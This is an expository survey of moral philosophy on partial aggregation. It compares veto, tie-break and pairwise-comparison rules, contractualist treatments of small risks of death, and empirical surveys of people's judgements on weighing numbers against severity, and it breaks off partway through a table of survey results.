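Steuwer keeps the matching procedure but adds a veto. A person with a strong claim can exclude every claim of an irrelevant type if counting those claims would prevent her rescue. In Kamm's case, A can veto the sore throat, so we may save either life. In the first example, the dying person would still lose by 102 to 100 after a veto, so we count the mild claims and B wins. In the lifeboat case, the mild claims are on the dying person's side, so she has no reason to exclude them. Steuwer derives both the matching and the veto from the principle that we should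 not fail to save someone for the sake of people whose claims are irrelevant to hers.

*Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (Hart 2022) shows a drawback of the veto with a case like this one. Group A contains ten people facing severe impairments, with claims totalling 340, and group B contains a hundred people facing mild ones, with claims totalling 1,000, so B wins. One dying person then joins A and two join B. The dying person in A can now veto the mild claims, so these additions make B lose by 440 to 200, even though B gained more dying people than A.

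Hart traces the trouble to using the same cut-off to decide whether a claim can help match a stronger claim and whether it can break a tie once the stronger claims are matched. He sets a lower cut-off for breaking ties. In his illustration, a claim must be a quarter as strong as another to match it, but only a sixteenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim to break a tie. A sore throat falls below both cut-offs, while the loss of a hand, with a claim of 12.5, falls between them. A hundred people who will each lose a hand therefore cannot outweigh one death, but they can decide between two groups that each contain a dying person.

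To explain the difference, Hart suggests that a dying person has both a claim to be saved and a weaker claim to an equal chance of being saved. When another dying person's claim matches hers, only the weaker claim remains, and the loss of a hand may be serious enough to outweigh it. His procedure also handles the case with the extra deaths. The mild claims are above a sixteenth of 100, so they can match the severe claims in A and then break the tie in favour of B.

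Anyone who shares Kamm's judgement about the sore throat must accept that adding the same claim to both sides can change what we ought to do. We should cure the sore throat if nobody is dying, but we may ignore it once a dying person is added to each side. Steuwer accepts a more striking change. On his view, group A, with one death and one mild claim, defeats group B, with three severe claims, by 110 to 102. But if another dying person joins each group, the one in B can veto the mild claim, and B wins by 202 to 200. Steuwer defends this on the grounds that someone could now complain of losing her life over a mild impairment. Hart avoids this reversal because he lets mild claims break ties, but he still needs a cutoff, so a claim just above a sixteenth of the strength of a death can decide who lives, while no number of claims just below it can.

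### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that every form of partial aggregation has one of two unacceptable consequences, both of which arise in a single example. Hart replies in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) that partial aggregators can avoid one and accept the other.

Suppose we can save either group A, which contains one dying person, or group B, which contains a thousand people facing mild impairments. We should save A, because the mild claims are irrelevant to a death. Then a hundred people facing severe impairments join A and three join B. If we match the strongest claims first, the three severe claims in B match the death. The thousand mild claims in B (total strength 10,000) then outweigh the hundred severe claims in A (3,400), so we should now save B, even though A gained ninety-seven more people facing severe impairments than B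 did. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view could imply this. He adds that the same result follows even if the people joining A have somewhat stronger claims than those joining B.

Hart avoids the problem by matching claims with the closest relevant claims first. The three severe claims in B then match three of the hundred in A, leaving B with nothing that can count against the death, and A wins. He argues that this is also more respectful, because if we cannot save someone from paraplegia, it is better to be able to tell her that we were saving others from paraplegia than that we were saving their fingers. Steuwer reaches the same verdict by letting the dying person veto the mild claims.

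The table applies five rules to the examples so far, with Hart's column using both his separate cut-offs and his order of matching.

| Group A | Group B | Anchoring by competition | Anchoring by strength | Matching from the strongest down | Steuwer | Hart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death, 1 mild | 3 severe, a billion mild | A | B | B | B | B |
| 1 death, 11 mild | 3 severe | A | B | A | A | A |
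| 1 death | 1 death, 1 sore throat | Either | Either | B | Either | Either |
| 1 death, 10 severe | 2 deaths, 100 mild | A | A | B | A | B |
| 1 death, 100 severe | 3 severe, 1,000 mild | A | A | B | A | A |

Only Hart's procedure gives the critics of the other rules the verdict they want in every row. It is also the most complicated of the five, and he designed it with many of these cases in mind.

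Horton's other objection is about combining separate choices. If we can save either one person from death or three people from severe impairments, we should save the three. If we can save either a hundred people from severe impairments or a thousand from mild ones, we should save the thousand. Now suppose we can save either the dying person and the hundred, or the three and the thousand. This is the choice in the last row of the table, and Steuwer and Hart both say that we should save the dying person and the hundred, even though we should save neither group when the choices are separate.

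Steuwer and Hart each show that no partial aggregator can avoid this kind of result. We can pair the same groups differently, with the dying person against the thousand mild claims and the hundred severe claims against the three. The dying person and the hundred now win. If combining two winning groups always produced a winning group, we would have to save both sides, which is impossible. Any view that gives the usual verdicts on these four simple choices must therefore reject that principle. A partial aggregator faces this consequence in any case, so Horton's two consequences are not alternatives.

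Hart thinks we can give up the principle. He compares the groups to football teams, where a team whose players are each better than their counterparts can still lose to one that plays well together. Claims interact too, because the presence of a dying person affects whether a mild claim counts. Hart also explains why this consequence is less troubling than the one he avoids. When a hundred people with severe impairments joined A and only three joined B, the addition to A was larger and in no respect weaker. When we combine the separate choices, one side gains more people and the other gains people with stronger claims, so neither has the advantage in every respect.

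Horton tries to show that the result is absurd by imagining two pairs of buttons. On your left, one button saves the dying person and the other saves the three. On your right, one saves the hundred and the other saves the thousand. You may press one button in each pair, but your arms are slightly too short to reach both pairs at once. It seems you should save the three and then the thousand. If your arms were a little longer, you could press two buttons together and save the dying person and the hundred instead, so whether she lives would depend on the length of your arms.

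Hart replies that pressing the buttons together makes no difference. As long as you can choose freely from each pair, you face two separate choices and should save the three and the thousand. They become a single choice only if something links them, such as a shared wire that prevents you from saving both the three and the hundred, or both the dying person and the thousand.

This answers the point about arms, but the wire raises a problem that is almost as awkward. It removes only the two mixed combinations, neither of which you would have chosen. Yet without them, you should save the dying person and the hundred rather than the three and the thousand. Partial aggregators already accept that options nobody takes can affect a choice, but they usually explain this by pointing to a new person with a strong claim. Here the same people have the same things at stake with or without the wire, so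 Hart needs another explanation.

### More than two options

Suppose we can save one person from death (100), ten people from severe impairments (340) or a hundred from mild ones (1,000). The severe claims defeat the death claim and the mild claims defeat the severe ones, but the death claim defeats the mild ones, so every option loses to another. Voorhoeve sets the mild claims aside because someone is dying, as in the earlier choice involving lost fingers, so on his view we should help the ten.

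Mann agrees with this verdict but not with Voorhoeve's method. She describes a case in which the method goes wrong, adapted here to the same strengths. We can (a) save one person from death, (b) save ten people from severe impairments, or (c) save nine of those ten and also save a hundred people from mild impairments. The ten severe claims (340) outweigh the death, and so do the nine alone (306), so we will choose either (b) or (c). Between those two, a hundred mild claims compete with one severe claim and should win easily. Voorhoeve's method still does not count the mild claims, so it favors (b) by 340 to 306.

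It can also be unclear how strong a claim is when there are more than two options. In another of Mann's cases, we can keep one person in full health and leave a million others with headaches, let her die and cure the headaches, or let everyone die. If we measure each person's claim from the worst that could happen to them, the million also have claims to be saved from death, and all of these claims count. Suppose death is worth 0, life with a headache 99, and full health 100. Letting the one person die then satisfies claims worth 100,000,000, while saving her satisfies claims worth 99,000,100. So merely having the option of letting everyone die would justify curing the headaches instead of saving her life.

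Mann avoids both problems by comparing only two options at a time. When we compare saving the one with curing the headaches, the million stand to lose only relief from a headache. If some option is undefeated in these comparisons, we should choose it. If the leading options form a cycle, we score each one by adding up the claims in its favor that still count in its worst defeat. In the three-way choice, the dying person loses to the severe claims and scores 100, while the severe claims lose to the mild ones and score 340. The mild claims lose to the dying person and score zero, because none of them counts against a death. The severe claims score highest, so we should help the ten.

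Mann compares this to boxing. If each of three boxers has won one fight and lost one, we might still think less of the one who lost by a knockout. She rejects the simpler rule of choosing the option with the narrowest defeat. The mild claims lose by 100, the death by 240 and the severe claims by 660, so under that rule we would have to help the people with mild impairments. She also rejects a rule of Campbell Brown's under which all three options are permissible, because we could then still choose to help the people with mild impairments.

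Tomlin doubts that the relevance view applies to hospital budgets. ARC covers claims that we cannot satisfy together, but a hospital can usually afford to treat any two of its patients, though not all of them. He imagines a dying patient whom a hospital can save cheaply, some patients with severe impairments that are very expensive to treat, and many with mild impairments that are cheap to treat. If the dying patient's claim makes the mild claims irrelevant, the hospital should save her and spend the rest of its money on the severe cases. But the hospital can save her either way, so respect for her claim gives it no reason to neglect the mild cases.

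Mann defends the relevance view against this objection too in her doctoral thesis, and pairwise comparison suggests a reply. The hospital can compare complete plans for spending its budget, two at a time. A patient treated under both plans has no claim in that comparison, so when both plans treat the dying patient, the mild claims count against the severe ones.

Other budgets are more difficult. In another of Tomlin's cases, a hospital has $1 million. Saving one patient's life costs $500,000, each of forty severe cases costs $25,000, and each of 10,000 mild cases costs $100. Suppose the hospital is considering three plans, with as many patients in common as possible:

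- save the dying patient and treat 5,000 mild cases;
- treat three severe cases and 9,250 mild ones;
- treat all 10,000 mild cases.

The plan with three severe cases defeats the plan that saves the dying patient, by 102 to 100, because the extra mild claims do not count against a death. Treating all the mild cases defeats the plan with three severe cases, but saving the dying patient defeats treating all the mild cases. Mann's method gives 102 to the plan with three severe cases, 100 to saving the dying patient and zero to treating all the mild cases, so by that method the hospital should treat the three severe cases and let the patient die.

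A fourth plan would treat two severe cases and 9,500 mild ones. It defeats the plan to treat three severe cases, which has only one extra severe claim, worth 34, against the new plan's 250 extra mild ones. This lowers the three-case plan's score from 102 to 34. The new plan scores 68, and the plan that saves the dying patient still scores 100, so the hospital should now save her. Whether she is saved therefore depends on whether the hospital could treat two severe cases instead of three, an option it would not choose.

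Tomlin also considers dividing the budget into a series of smaller contests, starting with the money that could save the dying patient. Three severe cases are enough to outweigh her claim, and treating them costs only $75,000. The hospital could spend the other $425,000 on mild cases, which would do far more good than treating more severe ones. But it would then be treating mild impairments with money that could have saved her life. Tomlin does not know whether the hospital can do this and still respect her, and the philosophers he has asked disagree with one another.

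## Small harms for certain and small chances of grave harm

In the cases so far, the agent knows what will happen to each person, but public officials rarely do. Suppose one policy would give five million people a headache, and another would expose each of them to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Under the first, nobody suffers anything worse than a headache, while under the second, almost everyone is unharmed but about five people die, even though both policies seem to spread a tiny burden over a large population.

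If *N* people each face a probability *p* of some harm, the expected number of victims is

*Np*.

If the risks are also independent of one another, the chance that there will be at least one victim is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The expected number grows in proportion to the population, without limit. The chance of at least one victim grows almost as fast at first and then levels off as it approaches certainty. For a one-in-a-million risk of death, the figures are:

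| People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost exactly 100% |

Whether the risks are independent affects the chance of at least one death, but not the expected number of deaths. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, compares several ways of exposing each of forty million Californians to a one-in-forty-million chance of death. In one, a giant roulette wheel is certain to kill exactly one of them. In another, forty million guns each fire at random, and together they have a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person and a 26 per cent chance of killing two or more. In a third, a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing everybody and otherwise does no harm. The expected number of deaths is one in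 every case, but the chance that anyone dies ranges from certainty to one in forty million. Much of the disagreement about risk is over whether to look at each person's own chance of dying, the expected number of deaths or the chance that someone dies.

### From one death to five million headaches

The chain argument leads from a death to a headache through many intermediate harms. In his 1998 paper, Norcross needs only one intermediate step, a small risk of death. He asks us to imagine Agnes, a young woman dying of a fever in a remote village. Norcross supposes that you have the antibiotics to save her, but that if she dies, and only then, a billion people will escape a day-long headache. Most people would say that you must save her, and that her death would be worse than any number of headaches. Norcross argues that they are already committed to denying this, because they accept two other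 claims:

1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death.
2. It is better that five million people each face that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours.

If "better than" is transitive, it follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

The first claim is plausible because we expect five of the five million to die, and there is a 96 per cent chance that at least two will. The second is plausible because any one of them would probably choose the risk over the headache. People accept a small risk of death when they drive to the pharmacy for aspirin. If a death has a strength of 100 and a headache 0.01, as in the earlier examples, a one-in-a-million chance of death has an expected strength of 0.0001, a hundredth of the headache's.

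However, we accept the first claim when we think of the people who will die, and the second when we think of each person's chance of dying. Someone who always thought of the people who will die, and who would not trade deaths for headaches, would reject the second claim, while someone who always thought of each person's chances might reject the first. Norcross can reply that the risks are the same however we think about them, so his critics still have to say which claim is false. Rejecting the first seems to mean letting about five people die to save one, and rejecting the second makes it hard to justify ordinary activities such as driving.

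### Speed limits

Norcross argues in his earlier paper that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives every year, while inconveniencing a great many drivers somewhat. Most people nevertheless deny that the country is obliged to impose one. Some readers tell Norcross that he has convinced them it is. He answers that the same reasoning supports a limit of 40 or 30, and eventually abolishing private cars, which very few people would accept. Anyone who accepts some road deaths for the sake of convenience but would never let headaches outweigh a death must find a moral difference between the two cases.

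One possible difference is that nobody knows who the victims of higher speed limits are. Norcross imagines that an accident has killed almost everyone in New York City. In one version, the governor has the few survivors rounded up, records their names and has them killed. In another, he drops a hydrogen bomb on the city, so nobody learns who they were. The second is no better than the first. It also makes no difference whether the victims have been chosen yet. A law to execute two voters who will be picked at random tomorrow is as bad as one to execute two who were picked at random a few minutes ago.

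We can't assume that the victims of higher speed limits consented to them by voting for the government that set them or by choosing to drive. Only about 39 per cent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and many people killed on the roads are children. Many adults can reach a shop or a doctor only by road. Faster driving also burns more petrol, and the pollution kills people who may never go near a car.

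Those people do not benefit from higher speed limits either, so not all the victims share in the gains. Norcross also thinks that sharing in the gains would not make the deaths more acceptable. Killing someone to prevent headaches seems just as bad if the victim is a headache sufferer whose own headache goes away before she dies.

Norcross also argues that the certainty of the victim's death doesn't explain the intuition. We have the same intuition if she must play Russian roulette using a revolver with only one empty chamber in a thousand, so that she might survive. The distinction between killing and letting die would explain our different judgements only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die, which he finds unacceptable.

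Each of these replies is convincing on its own, but the possible differences may matter in combination. Under the law to execute random voters, each voter faces a tiny risk and gets nothing in return. The headache sufferer gets something in return, but she is certain to die. A driver under a higher speed limit faces a tiny risk and benefits from the rule that creates it. None of Norcross's examples has both features, and some contractualists think we can justify a policy with both to everybody it affects. They still need to account for people who breathe the pollution but never drive.

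### Judging each person's prospects

Ex ante contractualists judge a risky act by each person's prospects before it is done. The best-known defence of this view is Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). They measure the strength of a person's complaint by multiplying the severity of the harm by the chance that the person will suffer it. Suppose that a vaccine would protect a hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, and that each child has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the vaccine. About a hundred children will die. But if the disease is bad enough, each child's prospects are better with the vaccine, so nobody has a complaint against vaccinating them all.

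Steuwer presents an argument by Frick for this verdict. If there were only one child, we should vaccinate her, because vaccination is the best bet for her. If we then learn of a second child in the same position, vaccinating him takes nothing from the first, so we should vaccinate both. We can keep adding children in this way, and one child's claim never competes with another's. The same reasoning can justify roads, large construction projects and air travel, as long as each person's risk is small enough compared with what she gains.

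The main objection is that the ex ante view favours identified people over statistical ones, meaning victims whose number we can predict but whose identity we cannot. In an example from Francis's *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random to be killed. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, which gives her a claim of 0.01 against Ted's 100, so Ted wins every pairwise comparison. A relevance view that discounts claims in the same way gives the same result, because a claim of 0.01 is far too weak to count against a death. On both views, we would have to save Ted and let 800 people die. In a more extreme version, Ted will lose only his left hand, and the lottery will kill a trillion people chosen from a quintillion. Francis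 thinks no acceptable theory could imply that we should save the hand.

Frick agrees that complaints cannot fully explain what we should do. He suggests that we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and that these can favour the 800. Francis replies that such reasons would have to add up when there are deaths on both sides, but not when there are headaches on one side and a death on the other. An account of reasons that worked this way would already determine how to aggregate under risk, and it is unclear what complaints would then contribute.

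Another objection is that the ex ante verdict can change as information arrives. Fried discusses two cases from Frances Kamm. In the first, a town lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian they kill. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, and Kamm approves. In the second, the town ensures that a driver cannot brake for a pedestrian if five patients would die as a result. Beforehand, this policy also improves everyone's chances, but Kamm rejects it because the pedestrian would be killed at a time when we know that running the risk is no longer in her interest. Fried asks why the pedestrian's later standpoint should count for more than her earlier one, when she is the same person throughout.

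Frick answers that when a policy is carried out in stages, each act must be justifiable to each person at the time it is performed. Choosing people by lot for dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, but we could not justify the experiments to those people once they had been chosen. This explains why the verdict changes, but a person's protection still depends on how early someone finds out who the victim is.

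Steuwer avoids this dependence on the agent's knowledge by discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for ignorance. Suppose a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who she is, but her fate is already fixed, so Steuwer gives her complaint its full strength. In the roulette wheel case, no one's fate is fixed, so each Californian has only a tiny complaint. Steuwer calls the first victim doomed and the second luckless. He illustrates why the difference matters with a wartime story, possibly untrue, about an air base whose pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights with extra bombs would have let the other half live, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that people object to dooming anyone to certain death.

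Strangely, on this view, whether we may vaccinate everyone could depend on whether the rare deaths come from random mutations or from a genetic predisposition that no doctor can detect. Steuwer accepts this. His view is also still open to the objection about statistical lives. If the wheel were going to kill ten people, each Californian would face a one-in-four-million risk, and his view would still favour saving one identified man from losing a leg. Steuwer replies that each Californian would have to call an ambulance for the man even if the ambulance had the same small chance of running her over. This is a good reply to any one Californian, but it is less satisfying when we know that ten will die. Steuwer allows that enough statistical deaths could override the man's complaint.

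### Judging the harms people will suffer

The alternative is to judge a risky act ex post, by the harms people will actually suffer. If a policy is almost certain to kill someone, someone has a very strong complaint against it, even though we don't know who. Michael Otsuka defends this approach by arguing that the victim will be a real person, not a statistical fiction. Judging ex post gives the right answer about Ted and the 800 New Yorkers, because there are deaths on both sides and more of them in New York.

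Critics complain that the ex post view would forbid much of ordinary life. Someone will die because of a new bridge, a chickenpox vaccine or a higher speed limit, and her complaint is stronger than that of anyone who would otherwise have had a longer journey or a week of chickenpox. Fried argues that if each person could look ahead and see how she would fare, then for almost every rule that permits risk, somebody would have grounds to reject it. John Broome called this result moral gridlock.

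Some ex post theorists try to limit this problem by giving full weight to a complaint only when someone is certain to be harmed. Steuwer thinks this makes too much depend on certainty. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. If we notice that the coin could land on its edge and harm neither, harm is no longer certain, but nothing important has changed.

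A more natural rule is to discount the complaint by the chance that anyone will be harmed, but this makes the size of the population matter oddly. In another of Steuwer's cases, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the authorities add a chemical to it. The chemical gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. If the state adds it for everyone, the chance that at least one person will die is 63 per cent. If Santa Barbara County adds it for its 450,000 residents, the chance is just over one per cent. On the ex post view, it could therefore be wrong for the state to use the chemical but permissible for every county to use it, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

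Francis makes a related objection based on the separateness of persons. Suppose that 99 million people, including Bill, each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. Someone will almost certainly die, so an ex post partial aggregator must say that the broken fingers do not count. But if Bill were the only ticket holder, the fingers would clearly count against his tiny risk. His risk is the same in both cases. The fingers stop counting only because many other people share his position, and a view meant to compare people one at a time should not allow that.

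An ex post theorist might answer that the strong claim belongs to whoever will in fact die. Francis replies that if that person is Bill, he should have the same strong claim when he is alone in the lottery. The agent does not know whether Bill will die, so such a claim could not help her decide.

Defenders of the ex post view also answer the argument about vaccinating one child at a time. They say the vaccine seems to be in each child's interest only because we don't know which children it will kill. A guardian who knew would refuse it for those children, and we already know that it will kill some. Steuwer accepts this answer when the children's fates are fixed in advance, but not when the deaths are a matter of objective chance, because then even someone who knew every relevant fact about a child would accept the risk for her.

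### Partial aggregation under risk

Partial aggregators have to decide how serious a small chance of death is when they test for relevance. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, starts from the headache case. As the one person's chance of dying falls from certainty to one in two, then to one in ten thousand, at some point we must prevent the headaches rather than the risk of death. Otherwise it would be wrong to drive to the shops for popcorn. But if enough people make enough trips like this, some of them will eventually kill someone for trivial benefits.

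Lazar and Voorhoeve both test for relevance by asking what a person would have to give up for others, but only Lazar lets the answer depend on how many others there are. He thinks I could have a duty to let both my legs go untreated so that a large enough group of people could each keep one of theirs. He finds the idea even more plausible under risk. Perhaps I need not put up with a headache to spare one stranger a one-in-a-million chance of death, but I must do so to spare ten million strangers that same risk each. Relevance then no longer depends only on comparisons between individuals, so Lazar cannot defend his limit on aggregation in the way Francis does.

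Francis keeps the comparisons between individuals and instead divides the strength of a claim into three:

- *Aggregative strength* is how much a relevant claim adds to the total on its side.
- *Relevance-retaining strength* is how well a claim can stay relevant when it competes with a stronger one.
- *Irrelevance-making strength* is how well a claim can make competing claims irrelevant.

Voorhoeve's rule uses one measure for how much a claim adds to the total, whether it stays relevant against stronger claims, and whether it makes other claims irrelevant. Francis discounts the first and third by probability but bases the second, relevance-retaining strength, on the worst harm the person might suffer. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of death therefore adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the total as certain death, but it still counts against a death, so the 800 New Yorkers outweigh Ted. A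 small risk of death also has little power to make other claims irrelevant, so we may still drive to the pharmacy for aspirin.

Francis also applies the proposal to a case in which there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die, while a hundred Texans are certain to die unless we help them instead. The expected number of deaths in New York is again 800, but there is a 99.99 per cent chance that nobody there is in danger. On both the usual ex ante and ex post views, we should help the Texans. Francis thinks we should help the New Yorkers, and argues that weighing other people's risk of death against the Texans' certain deaths would not disrespect the Texans in the way that weighing headaches against their deaths would.

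Steuwer had already objected to treating small risks of death as relevant to certain death. Suppose we can save only one of two people, and saving the first means calling an ambulance that has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. If that risk counts, we must save the second person, and the first dies because of a trivial danger to a third party. This resembles Kamm's case in which a sore throat decides which of two people lives. Francis could reply that a risk of death is at least the right kind of thing to weigh against a death, but it still seems harsh to deny someone an equal chance of rescue because of so small a risk.

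Joe Horton objects to a different consequence in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020). Suppose that a Californian chosen at random will die unless we act, and that everyone in Texas will have a migraine unless we help them instead. No single Californian's risk is large enough to make the migraines irrelevant, so Francis's view and the standard ex ante view both imply that we should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to save an identified person's life rather than prevent any number of trivial harms, but not to do the same for a person we have yet to identify. He adds that a theory with this result does not really capture the intuition that deaths matter more than trivial harms.

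Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015, and these systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people conclude that airlines must do without films. But if the factories making them leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, it would be much more plausible that production should stop. The estimate is very rough, as Francis admits, and we may accept the films only because we rarely think about the people who die. Still, the example makes it harder for Horton to claim that everyone intuitively treats identified and statistical deaths alike.

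The table shows how these views deal with the two claims in Norcross's argument, read as claims about what an agent should prevent. It uses the same strengths as before, with a cut-off of one quarter, and assumes different people face each harm. "The risks" are one-in-a-million chances of death for five million people.

| View | One certain death or the risks | The risks or five million headaches | One certain death or five million headaches |
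|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | The risks | The headaches | The headaches |
| Partial aggregation, ex ante | The death | The headaches | The death |
| Partial aggregation, ex post | The risks | The risks | The death |
| Francis's proposal | The risks | The headaches | The death |

People who hold the ex ante view reject Norcross's first claim, and those who hold the ex post view reject his second. Francis accepts both but still rejects the conclusion, so the three verdicts form a cycle. Francis points out that partial aggregation produces cycles even when there is no risk, so someone who already accepts those cycles may not see this one as much of a further problem. Anyone else must still either accept Norcross's conclusion or reject one of his premises.

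### Whether contractualists can regulate risk

Fried thinks these difficulties show that no principle that rules out aggregation can govern risk in general. She is concerned with socially useful activity that sometimes injures people, which causes most unintended harm. She argues that contractualists avoid the problem by treating certain and uncertain harms as different in kind. Scanlon, for example, says that we must rescue Jones from the transmitter room during the World Cup match. Yet he would let us build a network of new transmitters to improve reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, provided that the builders take adequate precautions.

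Fried thinks the distinction between certain and uncertain harms cannot justify such different verdicts. No real act is certain to cause harm, since even a loaded gun can misfire. How certain a harm seems also depends on how many acts we consider together. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million, it is very unlikely to kill any particular patient, but we can expect ten deaths if ten million people receive it. James Lenman thinks an individual may go for a drive because the risk is tiny, but a government setting speed limits must meet a stricter standard. Fried objects that these are the same journeys, considered one at a time in the first case and together in the second.

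Without the distinction, contractualists must choose between the ex post view, which leads to gridlock, and the ex ante view, which Fried thinks leads back to aggregation. Someone who does not know how a rule will affect her will want the rule that gives her the best prospects. If risks and benefits are evenly spread, that is roughly the rule with the best total outcome. Fried concludes that every rule about risky activity must trade some people's freedom to act against other people's safety, and that the numbers have to count in that trade.

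Aaron James, who defends an ex ante view in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, denies that contractualists who consider prospects must end up accepting full aggregation. His reply is most convincing when the risks are uneven. Suppose a factory can release its fumes over a hundred neighbours, giving each a one per cent chance of death, or over a region of five million people, giving each a one-in-a-million chance. The expected number of deaths is one among the neighbours and five across the region, so a full aggregator would release the fumes over the neighbours. An ex ante contractualist would release them over the region, because each neighbour's complaint is ten thousand times as strong as that of anyone in the region. The two views therefore differ, but the contractualist's choice leads to four more expected deaths, which again raises the objection about statistical lives.

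Another way to protect people from concentrated risks is to change how we add them up. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a proposal to apply a weight *w* to each person's probability of harm before summing:

*w*(*p*₁) + *w*(*p*₂) + … + *w*(*p*ₙ).

If *w*(*p*) is *p*, one certain victim counts the same as a thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm. If *w*(*p*) is *p*², the certain victim counts as 1 and the thousand people together count as 0.001. A weight that exaggerated small probabilities would make the thousand people together count for more than the certain victim. Beckers and colleagues note that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. A rule like *p*² can protect a person who faces an unusually high risk, but it still adds up different people's risks, so it supports Fried's claim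 that regulators have to aggregate.

Fried accepts that an uneven distribution of risk can be a good reason to depart from ordinary totals, but she thinks such cases are relatively rare because we usually don't know who faces more risk than average. She also allows that a contractualist and a utilitarian may adopt the same rule for different reasons. If cases of uneven risk are as rare as she thinks, the two will agree on the rule for most everyday risks and disagree only about what justifies it.

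## What people judge when they weigh numbers against severity

Partial aggregators often say their verdicts on paraplegia and headaches match common sense. Kneer and Viehoff tested this in three online experiments in the United States. They recruited 383 people and analysed the answers of 324, after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks or answered too quickly.

### How many cysts outweigh ten deaths

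The first experiment started with 127 participants, of whom 77 remained after exclusions. They read about four conditions:

- acute appendicitis, which kills within hours or days if untreated;
- a meningioma, here a non-cancerous growth in the lining of the brain that causes constant and often severe headaches;
- knee damage that rules out sport and aches for about an hour a day;
- a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized bump on the hand that causes mild pain about once a month.

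Participants read about a hospital manager, Dr Smith, who could afford one new operating room. Every three months, the room could treat either ten patients with the worse of two conditions or a larger number with the milder one. For each of the six possible pairs of conditions, participants either typed the number of milder cases at which Dr Smith should switch or chose the answer that no number would be high enough. The table gives the percentage who said that no number would be enough.

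| Ten patients with | Against meningiomas | Against knee damage | Against cysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Meningiomas | – | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | – | – | 86% |

Only 3 per cent of participants gave a number for every pair, as a full aggregator would. Another 39 per cent never gave a number. Kneer and Viehoff count the remaining 58 per cent as partial aggregators.

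Partial aggregators are a broad category. The 68 per cent of people who said no number of meningiomas could outweigh ten deaths include the 39 per cent who refused every trade. The other 29 per cent make up half of all partial aggregators, and they count as such only because they gave a number for some other pair. At most 29 per cent of the sample gave the answers philosophers usually have in mind, which are that enough cases of a serious condition can outweigh the deaths but no number of cases of a minor one can.

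Women and older people were slightly more likely to say that no number was enough. Kneer and Viehoff found no link between this answer and education, knowledge of philosophy, style of thinking or general moral outlook, which is some evidence that people's judgments about minor harms aren't just a product of philosophical training.

### Earlier surveys

Kneer and Viehoff adapted their four conditions from a 1996 study by Ubel and colleagues, who got very different answers from 42 university students. Only 40 per cent of the students said that no number of cured cysts would match saving ten lives, and only 5 per cent said so of meningiomas. The wording may explain much of the gap, since Ubel and colleagues asked how many cures would "equal the benefit" of saving ten lives, while Kneer and Viehoff asked what Dr Smith should choose. Voorhoeve thinks the 1996 study may understate how many people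 would always save the lives, because these are separate questions.

Damschroder and colleagues (2007) found a similar effect of wording in a representative sample of Americans. They also asked 827 people whether to cure ten people of quadriplegia or up to a million people of a less severe paralysis. Forty per cent would always cure the ten if the others had one paralysed foot, but only 7 per cent would if the others had paraplegia. When the researchers raised the limit to everyone in the world, 59 per cent of those who had always chosen the ten still chose them. Voorhoeve infers that about a fifth of the sample think that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the ten cases of quadriplegia, but that no number of paralysed feet could. He treats this as a minimum, because a paralysed foot is not a minor harm.

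Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas (1998) asked 83 Spanish students to choose between saving ten newborns and treating "a very large number" of other people. Most would save the newborns if the others had moderate pain, but would treat the others if their burdens were much heavier. The researchers suggested 100,000 as an example of a very large number. They reported only the majority answers and did not say how healthy the newborns would be.

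The strongest support for partial aggregation comes from the least representative sample. For a master's dissertation in 2015, Korbinian Rüger surveyed 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a European philosophy mailing list. He asked the two standard questions, one comparing a death with paraplegia and the other comparing a death with headaches. Voorhoeve, who reports the results, warns that people already interested in aggregation were probably more likely to take part.

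Luptakova and Voorhoeve tried to correct these faults. They used a broader British sample, asked what a health director should choose, and dropped participants who did not rank the three illnesses in the intended order, leaving 389. They first asked which programme to fund if each would cure 100 people. They then asked only those who chose the fatal illness how many cures of the lesser one would balance it.

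The next table compares the surveys. The grave harm is death in all of them except Damschroder and colleagues' study.

| Survey | People | No number of minor harms is enough | No number of serious harms is enough | Serious harms can outweigh the grave one, minor harms cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 | 40% (cysts) | 5% (meningiomas) | 36% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 | 24% (paralysed foot) | 4% (paraplegia) | 20% |
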